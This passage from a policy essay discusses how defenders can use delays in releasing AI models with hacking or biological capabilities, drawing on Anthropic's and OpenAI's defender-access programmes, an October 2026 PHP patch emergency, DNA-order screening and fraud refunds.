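| 2 months | 50% | 75% | 0% |
| 4 months | 75% | 94% | 50% |
| 6 months | 87.5% | 98% | 75% |
| 8 months | 94% | 99.6% | 87.5% |

Doubling the speed of repair achieves as much as doubling the delay, and it doesn't require any rival's cooperation. The first months of a delay help the most, if defenders use them. When a developer withholds a model without telling anyone what it can do, defenders lose some of that time.

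Even fixing 87.5% of flaws may not be enough. If there were 1,000 flaws, 125 would remain, and an attacker might need only one. Much depends on whether defenders fix the worst flaws first.

Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer. Several new threats might also arrive together. She still supports delaying the spread of a dangerous capability by a year or two, but wants most of the effort to go into using the delay.

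### Early access for defenders

When Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, it gave selected defenders access so they could use the delay. The launch partners in *Project Glasswing* (2026) were mostly large American technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, along with the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was admitting about 150 more organisations.

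Before the launch, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic reported in a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. By October it claimed at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). These figures draw on a survey of some of Anthropic's partners, so outsiders can't easily check them.

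Repairs have been much slower, at least in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws it has reported to the software's maintainers. The June figures below come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

| Open-source flaws | Early June 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
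| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched 532 flaws in about five months. Even if all of these came from the June backlog, they cleared only 35% of it, whereas they would have cleared 82% at the pace in the worked example. Meanwhile, Anthropic sent maintainers almost 3,500 new reports. It had already said in May that some of them had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

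In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found it suspicious that maintainers had patched so few flaws, and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Patrick Garrity was harsher in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, and compared that with the 37,966 possible flaws the company's models had flagged. The comparison is unfair, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. But maintainers had fixed only 4% of the flaws Anthropic reported by Garrity's count, and 12% by Anthropic's, which is still poor.

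Garrity has a better point about quality. Outside reviewers confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, but the maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not describing security flaws. Some of the gap may come from different definitions, since the reviewers count a bug as real even if its maintainer sees no need to fix it. But volunteers still spend time on reports that don't lead to a repair.

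He also reports that attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that he traces to Anthropic, and concludes that the company exaggerated the danger. The figure could equally be low because defenders repaired the flaws before attackers learned of them, which was the project's aim.

Companies that employ people to fix their code did far better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers using a publicly available Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. For open-source software, the main shortage now seems to be of people to check and repair flaws, so paying maintainers may prevent more misuse than another month's delay would. SecurityWeek reported that in August Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to groups that help maintainers, though credits pay for more AI use, not directly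 for maintainers' time.

OpenAI chose to admit more defenders and check who they were. A week after Anthropic's announcement, it said it would open its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels:

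- Anyone can use the ordinary model, which has the standard safeguards.
- Verified defenders get fewer refusals when they analyse malicious software or test a patch, but the model still blocks attacks on other people's systems.
- Defenders of critical infrastructure can apply for a more permissive model, with stricter checks on who they are and how they use it.

By early May, that third group could use a model roughly as good as Mythos Preview, according to a source in Axios's *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Competition between developers usually helps attackers, but here it let defenders whom Anthropic had left out turn to OpenAI within a month.

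Both programmes still favoured organisations with a security team. A small-town water company or a rural hospital wasn't among Anthropic's original partners, and might have nobody to act on a list of flaws. In September OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services. Anthropic has also started letting business customers submit code for Mythos 5 to scan and receive the results, without using the model directly. This is a promising way to include more defenders, because a dishonest customer learns about flaws only in the code he submits, though Anthropic would still have to make sure the code was his.

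In October Anthropic replaced Glasswing with three access levels of its own. It tested each level's safeguards on 50 difficult hacking tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for defenders at the lowest vetted level, and none for approved teams that test systems by attacking them. That vetted level is meant for analysis and repair, so blocking most attacks there may be right. But a defender who needs to prove that a flaw is dangerous has to pass another check that an attacker with an open-weight model doesn't face.

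Rival developers can't agree to hold back, but they do agree on the need for defence. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter asking for a worldwide surge in cyber defence. Signing required no sacrifice, but much of the defensive work wouldn't require any of them to give up a lead either.

### The PHP emergency

People who find a software flaw usually keep it secret for up to 90 days while the software's maker prepares a patch, then for about 45 days after the patch is released so that users can install it. In October 2026, the makers and users of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, had far less time to prepare and install a patch.

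Security researchers used OpenAI's and Google's models to find two critical flaws in PHP, which shipped emergency fixes on 21 October, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before sites could be repaired. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation.

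PHP's developers could write each fix once for everybody, but website operators had to install it themselves. If the number of unpatched sites had halved every three days, nearly a third of sites would still have been vulnerable on 26 October. A patch also helps attackers, because comparing the new code with the old can reveal the flaw. As AI gets better at this, users have less time to install a patch safely, so the days between a patch's release and its installation may be the most dangerous part of a repair.

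The case is encouraging in one respect, since people who wanted the flaws fixed found them first. They used models from companies that sell access, so withholding every capable model might have left the flaws for someone else to find. It is less clear why the worst didn't happen. Website owners may have installed the fixes quickly, the flaws may have been hard to exploit on ordinary sites, or attackers may have been slow.

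### Screening orders for DNA

An AI model can advise someone on making a dangerous virus, but the person still has to make it, which software can't do for them. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has been enormously costly but somewhat enforceable, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Biology has a similar but weaker bottleneck, since many researchers order the DNA they need from specialist companies, which can check each order and the customer's identity. Toner lists stronger screening by such companies as one possible use of an adaptation buffer.

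Companies that screen orders face much the same problem as AI developers. Suppose a provider makes $10 profit on an average order, and screening costs $4 for software and for staff to investigate suspicious requests. A competitor that doesn't screen can charge less and deliver sooner, so honest customers have little reason to stay with the careful provider. If an attack ever happens, most of the harm will fall on people other than the provider and its customers.

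Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium follow a common screening standard, so they don't undercut one another by skipping the checks, but a provider outside the consortium still can.

In 2024 Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and two colleagues reported a severe test of the screening. With the FBI's knowledge, they ordered fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, which American law controls, from 38 providers. Thirty-six, including most of the consortium members tested, failed by shipping the fragments. The fragments were legal to sell, and the researchers were still a long way from a weapon, because turning fragments into a working virus takes considerable skill.

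Improving most providers would not be enough. Even if 36 had refused and two had shipped, instead of the reverse, a patient buyer could have kept trying until he reached one of the two. To prevent that, a provider that refuses a suspicious order has to warn the others, as AI companies can do when they ban a fraudster.

Governments have mostly relied on voluntary screening and on conditions they attach to research money. In April 2024 the Biden administration published a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy DNA from providers that screen. This gave providers a financial reason to screen. In the example, a provider that dropped screening would save $4 an order but lose every federally funded customer. The framework also covered manufacturers of machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace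 it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

In early 2026, when no American law required every provider to screen, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make screening compulsory. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Britain published voluntary guidance for providers in 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a biotechnology law, but such proposals usually take more than a year to come into force.

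Screening also needs maintenance. In October 2025, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere disclosed a weakness they had found two years earlier in widely used screening software. They had kept it secret while the suppliers worked on a repair. The repaired programs caught about 97% of the test sequences that most worried the researchers. AI can therefore both weaken these barriers and help people strengthen them, but only providers that screen get the benefit.

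### Where defence can keep up

The usefulness of a few months' warning varies greatly from one kind of misuse to another.

| Misuse | Main defence after the capability has spread | Time needed | What defence can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on software | Finding and patching flaws | Days to months | Protect systems that nobody updates |
| Payment fraud | Delaying, checking and refunding suspicious payments | Seconds to weeks | Recover money that has left the banking system |
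| Biological weapons | Screening, disease monitoring, protective equipment, vaccines | Months to years | Undo deaths before a vaccine arrives |
| Intimate-image abuse | Criminal penalties and removal from websites | Hours to days for each image | Make people forget, or delete private copies |

Defenders have the best prospects against payment fraud. Even when a fraudster's message is convincing, the money usually has to pass through a bank, which can compare the payment with the customer's normal behaviour. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) explains that AI systems trained on past transactions can spot an odd one before any person would. At one of Anthropic's partner banks, Mythos Preview helped stop a $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

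Banks also need a reason to act. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most customers who are tricked into sending money to fraudsters. The rule puts the cost of this fraud on companies that can prevent it without knowing which AI model the fraudster used.

Software is the next most hopeful case, because one patch can protect millions of users and, unlike a vaccine, costs almost nothing to copy. But equipment in factories and hospitals may run for decades, and its owners may be unable to switch it off for an update. They can still keep it off the public internet or have a manual backup ready.

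The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, argues that defence against AI misuse is coming to resemble cybersecurity or fraud prevention more than arms control. This seems right for hacking and fraud but wrong for biology, where a defence can take months to develop. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. Governments and vaccine makers have since set a goal of 100 days. If cases doubled every week and nothing else slowed them, an outbreak would grow about 20,000-fold in that time.

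A six-month adaptation buffer can't close such a gap by itself. Six months is long enough to order protective equipment or require DNA screening, but new factories and vaccines that work against whole families of viruses take years. In early 2025, Toner suggested that the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices create known pathogens. Governments can do most of this work before anyone knows which disease to expect, and it would also protect people from natural pandemics.

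Intimate-image abuse is hard to limit because each incident is small enough for the authorities to overlook, and the harm is done once classmates or colleagues have seen the picture. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required websites that host users' posts to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. That can stop an image from spreading further, but the victim usually has to find it first, and the law doesn't apply to the offender's own computer. Criminal penalties may deter more people from this abuse than from hacking, because the offender is often someone the victim knows and the police can find.

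### Does defence favour releasing models widely?

Some people conclude that developers should release capable models to everyone. Honest users greatly outnumber attackers, and a company can use a model to check its own source code, which outsiders often can't see. No developer can know every small firm whose software matters, so any list of approved defenders will leave some out. Bernardi and colleagues add that a society that has adapted can restrict open-weight models less and enjoy their benefits to research and competition.

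OpenAI accepts part of this argument. According to TechInformed, its April action plan called for giving advanced models to trusted defenders under tighter controls instead of restricting them to a small approved group. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, describes the present as a "defender's window" before advanced hacking abilities become widely available. That is a reason to give defenders these abilities quickly, without giving them to attackers at the same time.

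The worked example can show how much the order matters. Suppose early access goes to companies whose software contains a share c of all the flaws, and they have L months before general release. Everyone repairs flaws at the same pace once they have the model. Compared with releasing it to everyone at once, early access reduces attackers' opportunities, measured as unfixed flaws multiplied by the months they stay open, by

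c × (1 − (1/2)^(L/2)).

With a six-month lead, the reduction is 52.5% if the list covers 60% of the flaws, but only about 9% if it covers 10%. The complaint that small organisations are left out is therefore a strong argument for a longer list, but a weaker one for immediate release. A longer list is harder to vet, though, and one dishonest member could give attackers an early start.

The calculation also assumes that attackers have no equally good model of their own. That was probably true for the most difficult hacking when Anthropic launched Glasswing, but it became much less true in November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro became available for anyone to download. A developer that still refuses comparable help to an unvetted hospital may now hinder defenders more than attackers. Ordinary security practice would also have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks that British officials reported that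 month, so installing updates would have helped many victims more than a better model.

Wide release also helps defenders much less outside software. A biologist can use a capable model to design a vaccine, but the vaccine still has to be tested in trials and manufactured, while an attacker doesn't need anyone's approval. An image model that can generate fake nude images of a stranger offers her almost nothing she could use to protect herself.
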